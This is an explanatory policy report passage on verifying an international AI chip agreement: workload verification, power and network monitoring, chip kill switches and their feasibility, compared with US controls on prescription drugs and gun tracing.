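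Secrecy is the other difficulty, since an inspector can't continue the training without the model. One solution is a small cluster of chips that both governments have vetted and guard together, with no connection to the outside. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no chips trusted by both sides. Powerful machines would repeat the work, while separate, much simpler devices would calculate the fingerprints, compare the results and control what information got out. Only one side would need to trust each of these simple devices. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a calculation was correct without revealing the model, but Shavit judged it too inefficient for training runs of this size.

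### Power and network measurements

Repeating declared work shows that it happened. It doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. For that, inspectors need an account of the data center's whole computing capacity:

unexplained computing = estimated total computing − declared computing

The estimated total is the weak point, as yield was in a chip factory's accounts. Inspectors could measure a data center's electricity use and estimate how much computing it should allow. But AI chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, so an operator could claim that its software was inefficient and use the difference for something else. If inspectors watching 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 2 percent (an invented figure), they could miss 2,000 chips' worth of computing, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in about six days. Plan A would permit much larger models, so the same error would matter less.

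Measurements can also indicate what chips are being used for. Training usually draws high power steadily for weeks, and its chips exchange data constantly. Ansari reports that software using data on power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in these tests weren't trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who were. Ansari also found no published estimate of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

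Inspectors would learn more by attaching a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips. They could compare this data with the declared work, or choose samples from it and repeat the computation. Inspectors could add taps to existing servers, so governments wouldn't have to wait for new chips. But no one has yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, and the strongest versions of the tap would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

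One of those stronger versions is a "guarantee processor", a second chip in a sealed case with the AI chip that monitors all instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations and record which data a model was trained on. Its designers, who also proposed the private location check in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, are confident that some version is technically feasible but think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip down.

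### Features built into the chips

The best place to measure what a chip is doing is on the chip itself. An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data transfers. But Nvidia included these counters to help programmers find faults, so someone who controls the chip's basic software may be able to interfere with them.

The H100 can also run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't look into, and produce a signed statement identifying the program. Cloud customers use this to keep their data private from the cloud company. An inspector could use it to confirm, without seeing the model, that a developer had run a particular safety test. In the versions that Ansari reviewed, the protection covered one chip at a time, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Nvidia had said it would extend the protection to multiple chips.

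An inspector also has to trust whoever made the chip. American inspectors would have little reason to believe a statement signed by a Huawei chip, and Chinese inspectors might suspect that Nvidia had built in a secret way to forge one. Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers one of the most serious problems with built-in features. They suggest open designs that both sides can examine, and ways to check that a finished chip matches its design. Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem, because the two countries could build or vet them jointly.

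Governments could rely on people as well as devices to detect violations. Employees can report violations, inspectors can interview staff, and each country's intelligence services will be watching anyway. These methods need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government could threaten its own engineers, so Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from it.

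### How ready these methods are

Baker and colleagues list six ways to check compliance: built-in chip features, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Each could in principle work on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but conclude that someone could probably get around the three technical approaches until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer-reviewed, draws on earlier publications, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis. It is evidence that the known obstacles can be overcome, but it does not show that anyone has built a working system.

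Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four classes. "Currently deployable" means that there is at least a functioning prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to becoming real. The mechanisms for checking or controlling use came out as follows:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
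|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Inspecting data centers; collecting cloud companies' records; rough power monitoring; recognizing training when the operator cooperates |
| Near-term | Identifying cloud customers; recognizing training when the operator tries to disguise it |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; proof of learning; guarantee processors; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them; built-in limits on links between chips |

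The mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are mainly in the lower half of the table. Those that work now are better suited to a government regulating companies that mostly obey it. Ansari took these ratings from published work and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so laboratories may be further along than the table suggests.

Estimates of the delay vary a lot. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the technology that Plan A needs, but its author isn't neutral, having just recommended grants to organizations developing it. According to Ansari, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters that resist tampering, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work started at the end of 2026, that point would come between 2032 and 2034, well after the deal in the scenario. The one-to-two-year estimate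 is more believable for taps and sensors on existing servers. Four years may also be too long for counters to reach enough chips, because if capacity keeps doubling every nine months, chips sold in the next three years will have about fifteen times the computing power of all those in use today.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly expects that checks on data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Harack is less hopeful about checking AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where inspections would face severe political resistance.

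*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey posted on the forum LessWrong by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools were not ready as of December 1, 2026. David expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance in other ways, such as with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow some data centers to reopen. Even imperfect tools would therefore be valuable, since the alternative is to lose everything else the chips are used for.

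### Halting chips from a distance

Until a built-in mechanism is ready, Plan A's data centers would have cruder kill switches or be easy to stop in some other way, such as by cutting the power.

In the more sophisticated designs, a chip stops after a certain amount of computing unless the authorities send a new license signed with their secret key. Disconnecting the chip from the network could defeat a location ping, but here it would only keep new licenses from arriving. James Petrie, one of the researchers behind the guarantee processor, proposes spreading 10,000 small license-checking circuits across each chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up only about half a percent of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may not be enough for a circuit that also needs protection against physical attacks. In a milder variant from the research organization RAND, a chip without a license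 would slow down to 1 percent of its normal speed.

A government with a specialized laboratory could probably alter a single chip to ignore its license. Ansari says doing that to thousands of chips would be far too expensive, and worries more about someone adding a hidden flaw to every chip during design or manufacture. Chips in whitesites would be safer than smuggled ones because inspectors could check them for signs of tampering.

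It is harder to decide who may use the switch than how it should work. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, but under Plan A either government could act alone. If China had to approve a halt to Chinese chips, it could block the United States from using the switch in response to Chinese cheating. Without that requirement, either country could stop the other's AI services during an unrelated crisis, and by 2040 much of the economy would depend on those services.

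The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. But American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies a small part, so at today's proportions a mutual halt would hurt the United States far more. Other countries would have no switch. Ansari sees sovereignty, more than engineering, as the main obstacle to remote halting, and notes that international nuclear inspectors have no authority to turn off a reactor.

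### Whether phones and laptops could replace AI chips

Monitoring AI chips would achieve little if a developer could train a frontier model on ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which is hundreds of millions of devices. Each has little memory and a slow connection, so together they would train a model much more slowly than AI chips with the same combined speed. A government might be able to enlist that many devices, but not secretly.

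The estimate will change over time. If the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, then in two years a model as capable as today's best would need only about 1 percent of the world's devices. Newer frontier models would need more. Plan A is built around the frontier, so it could work despite this for a while, but an agreement to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability could not. Astral Codex Ten accepts that no such deal would work once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, because anyone might be hiding a few computers.

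Nobody would need a license to own a laptop, and the total number of devices could grow as well. If production of phones and computers were on course to reach about twice today's level, Plan A would limit production through tradable permits, require chips to be redesigned so that they couldn't train AI, or both. At current growth rates, that would not happen until the mid-2030s.

Scattered AI chips are a more realistic worry than phones. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on chips spread across several continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes. The largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of frontier training, but the method could keep improving. Inspectors therefore can't search only large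 buildings, and need the factory and sales records to find small groups of chips.

### Whether the two governments would agree

Plan A needs a US government that sees superintelligence as a danger, wants a deal with China and is willing to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. The scenario assumes that Washington makes these decisions, but it argues that China would agree because it shares some of the fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The agreement would have to last from 2029 to 2040. Some arms control treaties have lasted longer, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran broke down within a few years.

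In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using these talks to agree on guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. The talks would be a modest start, since exchanging warnings about accidents requires much less trust than admitting inspectors.

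Critics doubt the rest will follow. A Semafor columnist wrote in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government that had come to fear superintelligence would leave it to private companies instead of taking them over. According to the website Timewell, the project itself gives Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and considers an unrestrained race the most likely outcome.

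The deal's terms are also incomplete. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no real procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to agree each time they raised the limit on capability, and accurate information from inspectors would not settle what to do if they disagreed.

The researcher Tom Davidson raises a different objection, which Larsen takes seriously. Plan A would build up "dry tinder" by letting companies keep adding chips while limiting what they may do with them. If the deal collapsed, both countries could immediately use a huge stock of chips for the research they had been holding back. Larsen suggests limiting the number of chips instead, and thinks this would be easier to enforce. It would rely more on counting chips, which inspectors could do now, and less on verifying their use, which inspectors can't yet do reliably. It would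 also leave fewer chips for everything else.

Some people who are undecided about slowing AI down support research on verification. One is Tim Fist, now at the Institute for Progress, who helped produce the early estimate of smuggled chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm, but they want the government to speed up work on verification. Little would be lost if the danger turned out to be small, and without this work, rival governments that wanted an agreement would have no good way to check it.

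## Controls on addictive prescription drugs

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered critics who had called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. He compared the rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. If the government can follow these drugs from the factory to the pharmacy without oppressing anyone, he argued, it can do the same with AI chips. The drug rules are more than fifty years old, so his argument can be tested against a long record. That record includes an epidemic during which drug companies reported shipping billions of painkillers and the government did little with the reports.

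### The argument from Xanax

Alexander starts by comparing Plan A with the controls on addictive prescription drugs. Drug factories and the pharmacies that buy from them must register with the government and accept inspections, and the pharmacies must also keep the drugs secure. Plan A would place similar requirements on chip factories, chip buyers and data centers.

He then argues that the drug rules do little harm. A month's supply of Xanax sells for $14. Companies keep releasing new versions of controlled stimulants (trivial ones, in his view), so the rules don't seem to have slowed innovation. They haven't produced a surveillance state either, because the government used powers it already had, and most people other than drug manufacturers noticed nothing. He expects chip rules to be easier to impose and no more oppressive, since there are fewer chip factories than drug factories and bigger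 companies own them. Alexander, a psychiatrist, concedes that the drug rules are maddening for doctors and patients, who face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional "crippling shortages".

He chose to compare chips with a licensed drug rather than a banned one. He points out that the ban on cocaine led to police raids, street searches and foreign cartels. Plan A would license chips. For Chinese buyers, though, today's US export controls on the best chips are more like the cocaine ban, and they have already created a smuggling trade. Plan A would weaken the motive for smuggling by letting China own chips legally.

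The forum post *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* asked for precedents for recording who holds each chip. It suggested that a good precedent would involve a physical, economically important, dual-use good whose owners must register it and report every transfer. The post listed guns, nuclear material, cars and real estate, and a reader added controlled drugs. Drugs fit the description fairly well as far as the pharmacy, but nobody registers who owns them after that.

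### From the factory to the pharmacy

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts addictive drugs into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin. Schedule II contains the riskiest medicines, including oxycodone and Adderall. Schedules III through V contain progressively safer ones, such as Xanax in Schedule IV.

Anyone who makes, imports, distributes, prescribes or dispenses these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), unless an exemption applies. Registrants may pass the drugs only to one another or to patients, and any drug that leaves this closed system counts as diverted. The DEA had 1.7 million registrants in 2019, according to the *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. About 1,400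 were manufacturers and distributors, and most of the rest were doctors, dentists, pharmacies and other health care providers.

DEA also sets a national quota each year for production of each Schedule I and II drug. It estimates the need from sales, stocks, export orders and a forecast by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each company that makes the raw drug gets a share of the national quota, and each company that turns it into pills gets a quota for how much it may buy.

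Manufacturers and distributors must keep Schedule II drugs in a safe or vault. A pharmacy may use a locked cabinet, or scatter the drugs among its other stock so that a thief can't easily find them. Registrants must count their stocks at least every two years and report a theft or significant loss within one business day of discovering it.

Manufacturers and distributors report their transactions to the DEA's *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*, which tracks each shipment up to the hospital, pharmacy or doctor that dispenses the drug. Sellers must separately report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones. State databases then record what each patient received, who prescribed it and which pharmacy dispensed it.

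The rules are much stricter for Schedule II than for Schedule IV:

| Control | Oxycodone, Adderall (Schedule II) | Xanax (Schedule IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration with DEA | Yes | Yes |
| Annual production quota | Yes | No |
| Official order form for each transfer between registrants | Yes | No |
| Distributors report shipments to ARCOS | Yes | No |
| Refills | None | Up to five in six months |
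| State prescription database | Yes | Yes, in nearly all states |

Xanax is an awkward example for Alexander because it is not subject to the controls that most resemble chip monitoring. Schedule II is a better comparison for a registry that records every transfer, and its quotas resemble the cap on chip production that the draft superintelligence treaty would allow.

### Prices and shortages

The makers and sellers of Xanax can't be spending more than its $14 price per patient each month on following the rules, unless they sell at a loss. But Alexander doesn't estimate what Xanax would cost without the rules, so they might account for 1 percent of the price or half of it. If they account for half, the same dollar cost would add only $7 to the price of a $40,000 chip, while the same proportion would double it, which would be a disaster for buyers. The dollar figure is the more plausible guide,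 because the work of registering and tracking an item doesn't grow in proportion to its price.

Shortages are a more serious drawback, and many of the complaints concern Schedule II drugs. When DEA proposed its quotas for 2026, it received 5,044 comments, many from patients who struggled to get painkillers or medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). DEA replied in *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) that FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone, and that shortages can come from manufacturing problems outside DEA's control. The patients could still be right, because a local pharmacy can run out of a drug even when there is no nationwide shortage.

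It is hard to tell how much quotas contribute to shortages. FDA announced a shortage of Adderall in October 2022. The following August, FDA and DEA said manufacturers had sold only about 70 percent of the amphetamine their 2022 quotas allowed, and could have made about a billion more doses. So the national total was not the constraint that year. But DEA divides that total among companies, and one that has used up its share can't simply use what a competitor left over.

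DEA also has trouble setting quotas on time. *Final Adjusted Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* shows that DEA was still changing the 2024 quotas for two stimulants in September of that year. It published its final quotas for 2026 on January 5, five weeks after the legal deadline. In *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027*, Anson, who writes for a news service for pain patients, says that companies can need six months to adjust their production and that the repeated delays have contributed to shortages of hydromorphone, a painkiller that hospitals inject. Anson also mentions a 142 percent rise in hydromorphone exports. DEA has proposed raising the hydromorphone quota by about a fifth for 2027, but it can't meet this year's deadline either, because comments are open until December 10, 2026.

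A chip registry would not cause shortages of this kind, because it would record chips without limiting production. A production cap could cause them, and the regulator would find demand harder to forecast than DEA does. FDA expects medical use of Schedule II opioids to fall by about 10 percent in 2027, whereas sales of AI computing power are doubling in less than a year.

Some limits on patients' access to drugs come from companies, not DEA. Drug distributors settled lawsuits over their part in the opioid epidemic and then tightened the limits on how much pharmacies could order. Commenters told DEA that pharmacies now hesitate to order more, even for dying patients, because a distributor might treat the increase as suspicious and end their contract. DEA correctly answered that its quotas impose no such limits on pharmacies. But distributors will tend to refuse orders because they risk punishment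 for a bad sale and risk nothing by refusing a good one. Chip sellers with know-your-customer duties have the same incentive when a small, unfamiliar cloud company places an order.

### The painkillers that companies reported

Drug companies shipped more than 100 billion doses of oxycodone and hydrocodone in the United States from 2006 through 2014, or about 36 pills per person per year, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in KFF Health News' *What Does An Opioid Crisis Look Like?* (2020). DEA already had these figures, which the newspaper got from DEA's ARCOS database. The public saw the first of them only after the Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper fought a yearlong legal battle, according to KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade*.

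The total includes pills that patients needed, and the companies say they were filling legitimate prescriptions. Even so, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic. Companies could report to ARCOS monthly or quarterly, so investigators often waited a year for complete data. The central database of suspicious orders contained reports from only 8 of the roughly 1,400 companies required to report them. The others had sent their reports to local DEA offices, and DEA couldn't find those reports when the auditors asked for them. A GAO official told Federal News Network that each company also decided for itself what counted as suspicious.

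The DEA had also authorized the production. It raised the national oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013 and made no large cut until 2017. An inventory check at the factories would have found nothing missing, as with the TSMC dies that reached Huawei, because the problem arose later in the supply chain.

Enforcement also weakened. DEA's strongest tool is an order that immediately suspends a registrant. The agency issued 59 of these orders in fiscal year 2011 but only 5 in 2015. Part of the drop followed the end of a campaign against Florida clinics that sold painkillers to almost anyone. DEA officials also grew more cautious after a 2012 case in which a judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, one of the largest distributors, and criticized DEA's evidence. DEA later produced more evidence and won. In 2016, Congress raised the standard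 of proof for such orders.

Investigators had to follow a fixed annual plan, and one complained of inspecting the same registrants repeatedly. A local office that chose its own targets did better. Between 2013 and 2016 it focused on pharmacies dispensing large amounts of pills, and 134 registrants gave up their registrations. The manager who described the operation thought her superiors would have preferred that she complete the plan.

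Most doctors and pharmacists had received their registrations without any investigation. If an applicant with a valid state license denied having a disciplinary record, DEA usually accepted the denial without checking it. Someone who lost a registration could apply again the next day. DEA re-registered a dentist who had already surrendered a registration twice and had a criminal record and a 25-year history of drug abuse.

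These failures weaken Alexander's argument from concentration. The painkiller business was also concentrated, with six companies distributing 76 percent of the pills, according to The Press Democrat's *More than 100 billion pain pills saturated US over nine years*. A regulator can easily find a few large companies and inspect their warehouses, but such companies can also afford to fight it in court, as Cardinal Health did. Inspectors could watch every plant that makes advanced AI chips, but that alone would not help an agency overrule a company as powerful as Nvidia.

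DEA has since improved its use of the data. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) suggested using algorithms to find orders out of line with those in neighboring areas, or unusual quantities of drugs that companies reported destroying instead of selling. In 2021, DEA introduced software to find such patterns, and GAO considers all four of its recommendations fulfilled. Distributors can now use an ARCOS lookup tool to help judge whether an order is suspicious. In 2024 and 2025, DEA also asked companies to report monthly, though they may still report quarterly.

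Better analysis might have stopped some pharmacies years earlier, but it could not have ended the epidemic, because the closed system covers only drugs that registered companies make. Since 2015, DEA has cut the quotas for most opioids by about 70 percent, according to Anson. Yet opioid overdose deaths rose from about 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017, with illegal heroin and fentanyl driving much of the later increase. A presidential commission reported the hypothesis that scarcer, more expensive prescription opioids had pushed some users toward illegal ones. Similarly, if a monitoring system covered only chips from TSMC and Samsung, China's own chip industry could supply buyers with unmonitored chips.

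### What the state databases record about patients

The state databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, are the part of the system that most resembles surveillance. Before writing a prescription, a doctor can use them to check whether other doctors have recently prescribed the patient the same drug. According to GAO, the federal government regards the databases as key tools for safe prescribing.

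Evidence that prescription-monitoring databases save lives is weak. In a 2018 review of 17 studies in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Fink and colleagues found low-strength evidence from ten studies that the databases reduced fatal overdoses, but three of the six studies that looked at heroin found that heroin overdoses rose. Program design seems to matter a great deal. In a 2018 study of Medicare patients, Buchmueller and Carey found less opioid misuse in states that required doctors to check the database, and no effect in states where checking was optional. The effect was stronger where doctors had to check in most circumstances than where they had to check only when they were suspicious.

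That result matters for chip sellers, whose legal duties have mostly depended on noticing red flags. If sellers behave like doctors, a registry they could choose to consult would achieve little, but requiring them to check it before every large sale might work.

DEA doesn't run the state databases, and some states limit or forbid federal access to them. But it uses prescription data to estimate how many opioids people divert, and treats overprescribing, visits to several doctors and cash payments as signs of diversion. Patients objected that people also change doctors when one retires and pay cash when they lose their insurance. DEA replied that in its experience such cases are few, but didn't give a number.

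Millions of patients have their prescriptions on file with a state government, so Alexander is wrong that the rules left nearly everyone outside the factories alone. The correction helps his case, because Plan A's rules would intrude less on individuals. They would apply to companies that make, buy or house AI chips, and very few people own one. The main exception would be customers who rent chips, because a cloud company that has to identify its users would hold records about them. But companies would have a complaint that drug makers don't, because Plan A's inspectors would check what a data center was computing, while the DEA monitors quantities of a drug whose formula is usually public.

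### A serial number on every package

ARCOS records quantities, not individual packages, so if police find a stolen bottle of oxycodone, they can't use the database to trace it to a particular shipment. The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 for some chip exports have the same limitation.

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 comes closer to a chip registry. Congress passed it mainly to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines out of pharmacies, so it covers most prescription drugs, addictive or not. The manufacturer prints a code on each package that contains the product number, a unique serial number, the batch and the expiry date. Each seller sends this information electronically to the next buyer, and a company that doubts a package can ask the manufacturer whether the serial number is genuine. The companies keep the records themselves, without a central government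 database, and must produce them when regulators investigate. Tracking ends at the pharmacy.

The industry needed more than the ten years the act gave it. Manufacturers were supposed to put serial numbers on packages by November 2017, but FDA delayed enforcement for a year. Companies were supposed to exchange data on each package by November 2023, but FDA allowed another year for that too. It then granted further exemptions until May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, November 2025 for larger pharmacies and November 2026 for the smallest, thirteen years after the law passed.

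A chip registry should be quicker to build. Much of the difficulty with medicines was connecting the computer systems of tens of thousands of pharmacies, whereas a few dozen plants and several hundred large buyers handle most AI chips. A chip's identity can also be verified electronically, unlike a bottle's. Still, the delays with medicines make it hard to believe that governments could set up a worldwide registry in under a year, as Scher and Thiergart estimated assuming wartime urgency.

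### National estimates and the UN conventions

Three United Nations conventions, from 1961, 1971 and 1988, extend drug control across borders, and the United States and China belong to all three. The 1961 convention, which covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, has the strictest accounting rules. Under it, each government estimates how much of each drug it will need in the coming year and sends the figures to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 independent experts in Vienna. The board can question these estimates, and it sets them itself for countries that submit none.

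The estimates limit each country's supply. Apart from small amounts for special purposes, the rule is:

manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other drugs + exports + planned additions to stock

Governments later report their actual production, use, stocks and trade, so the board can look for discrepancies. Every international shipment needs permission from both governments. When it arrives, the importing government returns the export permit, noting how much it received. US chip exports have had no equivalent. BIS might license a shipment to Malaysia without hearing from Malaysia that the chips had arrived. Such a confirmation would reveal whether chips vanished on the way, but not whether they left Malaysia a month later.

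The convention can affect domestic policy even in the United States. In April 2026 the Attorney General moved some medical marijuana to Schedule III, to which the usual quotas don't apply. In November DEA announced that it was working out quotas for this marijuana anyway, because the 1961 convention requires the country to prevent excess production. *The 800-Pound Gorilla in the Room* (2026), a press release from MMJ International Holdings, describes the announcement. The company has a commercial interest in how DEA regulates marijuana.

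The drug conventions show that rival countries will report their production and stocks of a sensitive good to an international body for decades. But that body, the International Narcotics Control Board, depends on what governments tell it. It can't send inspectors into a factory without the country's consent, and its most severe sanction is to recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with an offender. These powers may be enough for morphine, where a government has little to gain from cheating, but a government that hoped to win a race to superintelligence would have much more to gain from cheating on a chip agreement.

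### How chips differ from pills

Pills are used up when patients take them, so DEA has to monitor a constant flow of drugs and can't check afterward whether a pharmacy dispensed the pills its records say it did. An AI chip lasts for years, so an inspector can return and count it again. There are also far fewer chips to track. The painkiller shipments averaged 11 billion pills a year, or nearly 1,900 for every chip that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

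A drawback of chips' durability is that a diverted chip can work for its new owner around the clock until it breaks or becomes obsolete, while a diverted pill can harm one person once. Harm from drugs is roughly proportional to the number of diverted pills, but a few stolen servers are nearly useless for training a frontier model. A chip regulator could therefore ignore small losses that would matter to DEA, as long as it was sure that nobody was combining the diverted chips.

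Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out another difference: AI chips are optimized versions of hardware that billions of people own. They predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal threshold, and that regulators would respond by widening the rules until they covered ordinary computers. Nvidia has designed chips around US export limits more than once. Drug regulators have a similar problem with chemists who slightly alter banned molecules. Between August and October 2025, DEA added nine nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, to Schedule I. It has kept adding substances for decades without needing to control ordinary chemicals such as table salt. But new opioids remain distinct from ordinary chemicals, whereas an ordinary graphics card may one day be able to do what an H100 does now.

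The most important difference between chips and drugs is that people can use chips remotely. The DEA can concentrate on where drugs go because anyone who wants to use a drug has to physically obtain it. A closed system for chips would also have to include the people who rent them from abroad.

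## Controls on guns

Guns resemble AI chips more closely than pills do, because they last for years, carry serial numbers and can change owners many times. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* listed guns among its precedents, but conceded that many of these precedents lacked some of the right features. Most American guns lack the main feature, a record of who owns them now. After a crime, the federal government can only trace a gun to the person who bought it from a dealer. Canada registered ordinary rifles and shotguns, at many times the promised cost, and then abolished the registry.

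### How American police trace a gun

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed manufacturers and importers to put a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver, the main structural part. All gun businesses must record each gun they acquire and pass on. A dealer who sells to a member of the public must also keep a form identifying the buyer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses these businesses and runs the country's only gun-tracing center.

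A trace starts when police recover a gun and send ATF its markings. ATF asks the manufacturer or importer where the gun went, then follows it through the wholesaler to the dealer, whose form names the buyer. ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) says the center may trace guns only for genuine criminal investigations. Some large companies let the center search their electronic sales records by serial number, but the data stay with the companies.

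Gun dealers who close without a successor must send their records to ATF within 30 days. ATF's archive of these records held about 1.3 billion images in June 2025, according to its proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). ATF can't search the images by name or use text recognition on them. Even so, it used them to complete 46 percent of the traces that police requested in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

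Congress deliberately made the system this awkward. Every year from 1979, it barred ATF from spending money to centralize dealers' records, and it later made that ban permanent. A 1986 law also prohibits a federal registry of guns, owners or sales. Gun-rights groups fear that the government would use a registry to confiscate guns. In 2016, GAO found that the archive was lawful but that ATF had not always obeyed the spending ban.

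Machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons are an exception, because a 1934 law requires owners to register them. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency processed registration forms covering 5.8 million of these items that year. That is about the number of chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, although an item can be counted more than once if it changes hands. The US government can evidently handle that many registrations, so the lack of a general gun registry is a political choice.

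### How often a trace succeeds

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025 and counted 477,401 successful traces, or 73 percent. Its October fact sheet, ATF (2026), similarly says that roughly 75 percent produce a useful lead. For guns that police recovered in the United States, the success rate rose from 74.7 percent in 2017 to 79.8 percent in 2023.

ATF's success in tracing crime guns to a buyer varies by city. Between 2017 and 2021, it traced 88 percent of those from Milwaukee but only 58 percent of those from San Diego. Incomplete or invalid information about the gun is among the most common reasons traces fail, so better dealer records alone would not fix the problem.

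Even a successful trace usually doesn't identify the criminal. In 2022 and 2023, the gun was found with its buyer in only 12.8 percent of successful traces. It was found with someone else in 55.8 percent, and in the rest the police had not linked anyone to the gun. Federal law doesn't require private owners to record a sale, so a trace ends at the last known purchase from a dealer. Dealers must report a theft within 48 hours, but ATF notes that federal law doesn't require private owners to report one. Known thefts from private citizens still totaled more than a million guns between 2017 and 2021, according to HSToday's *Second Volume of National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment Analyzes Crime Guns*.

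The buyer's name can still be a good lead, especially if the sale was recent. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7 percent of sales over the previous twenty years, but 22 percent of the guns from that period that police recovered and traced in 2023. ATF reasons that thieves would take old and new guns alike, so the high share of new guns suggests that people are buying guns on behalf of criminals. But some thieves might prefer newer guns.

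Dealers must also tell ATF when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. Nearly a tenth of the crime guns that ATF traced to a buyer in 2023 came from such a sale. In one Atlanta case, a dealer reported young men paying cash for large numbers of military-style guns. ATF traced about 116 firearms and found a group smuggling them to Mexican cartels. ATF picked this case to show that tracing works, so it may not be typical. The scheme was much like those in which front companies bought AI servers for China.

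This kind of tracing would be much less useful for chips, because it begins with a recovered gun. American investigators rarely get hold of a chip that has reached a Chinese data center, though the TSMC die found in a Huawei processor was an exception. A regulator would need to count chips regularly to notice that any were missing.

### How long to keep the records

ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections of gun businesses in fiscal year 2025, or about one per business every nine years, leaving out licensed collectors. Inspectors found no violations in 54 percent of the inspections. The most common violation, cited 40,763 times, was failing to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns acquired and passed on.

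The government is now considering keeping less information. From 1985, dealers could destroy sales records after 20 years, until a 2022 rule required them to keep the records as long as they stayed in business. In 2026 ATF proposed returning to a limit of 20 or 30 years. The limit would also apply to ATF's own archive for the first time. The proposal is part of a package of 34 rule changes that followed President Trump's 2025 order on gun rights (Tuccille, 2026, *ATF Rule Changes Could Ease Restrictions for Gun Owners and Dealers*). The comment period ended on August 4, 2026.

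ATF argues that old records are expensive to keep and that police need them less and less. About 89 percent of successful traces in fiscal year 2025 used records less than 20 years old. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) replies that the rule could still hinder about 50,000 traces a year.

Letting dealers discard old records would probably hinder few traces. In fiscal year 2021, when dealers could do this, only 0.26 percent of traces failed because a record had been discarded. Emptying ATF's archive would hinder more, because over 50,000 traces in 2025 relied on archived records more than 20 years old. But the 20-year period would start when ATF received a record, which may be long after the sale, so at first the loss would be smaller than Parsons suggests. A chip registry would rarely need such old records,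 because few chips remain useful for 20 years.

### Guns without serial numbers

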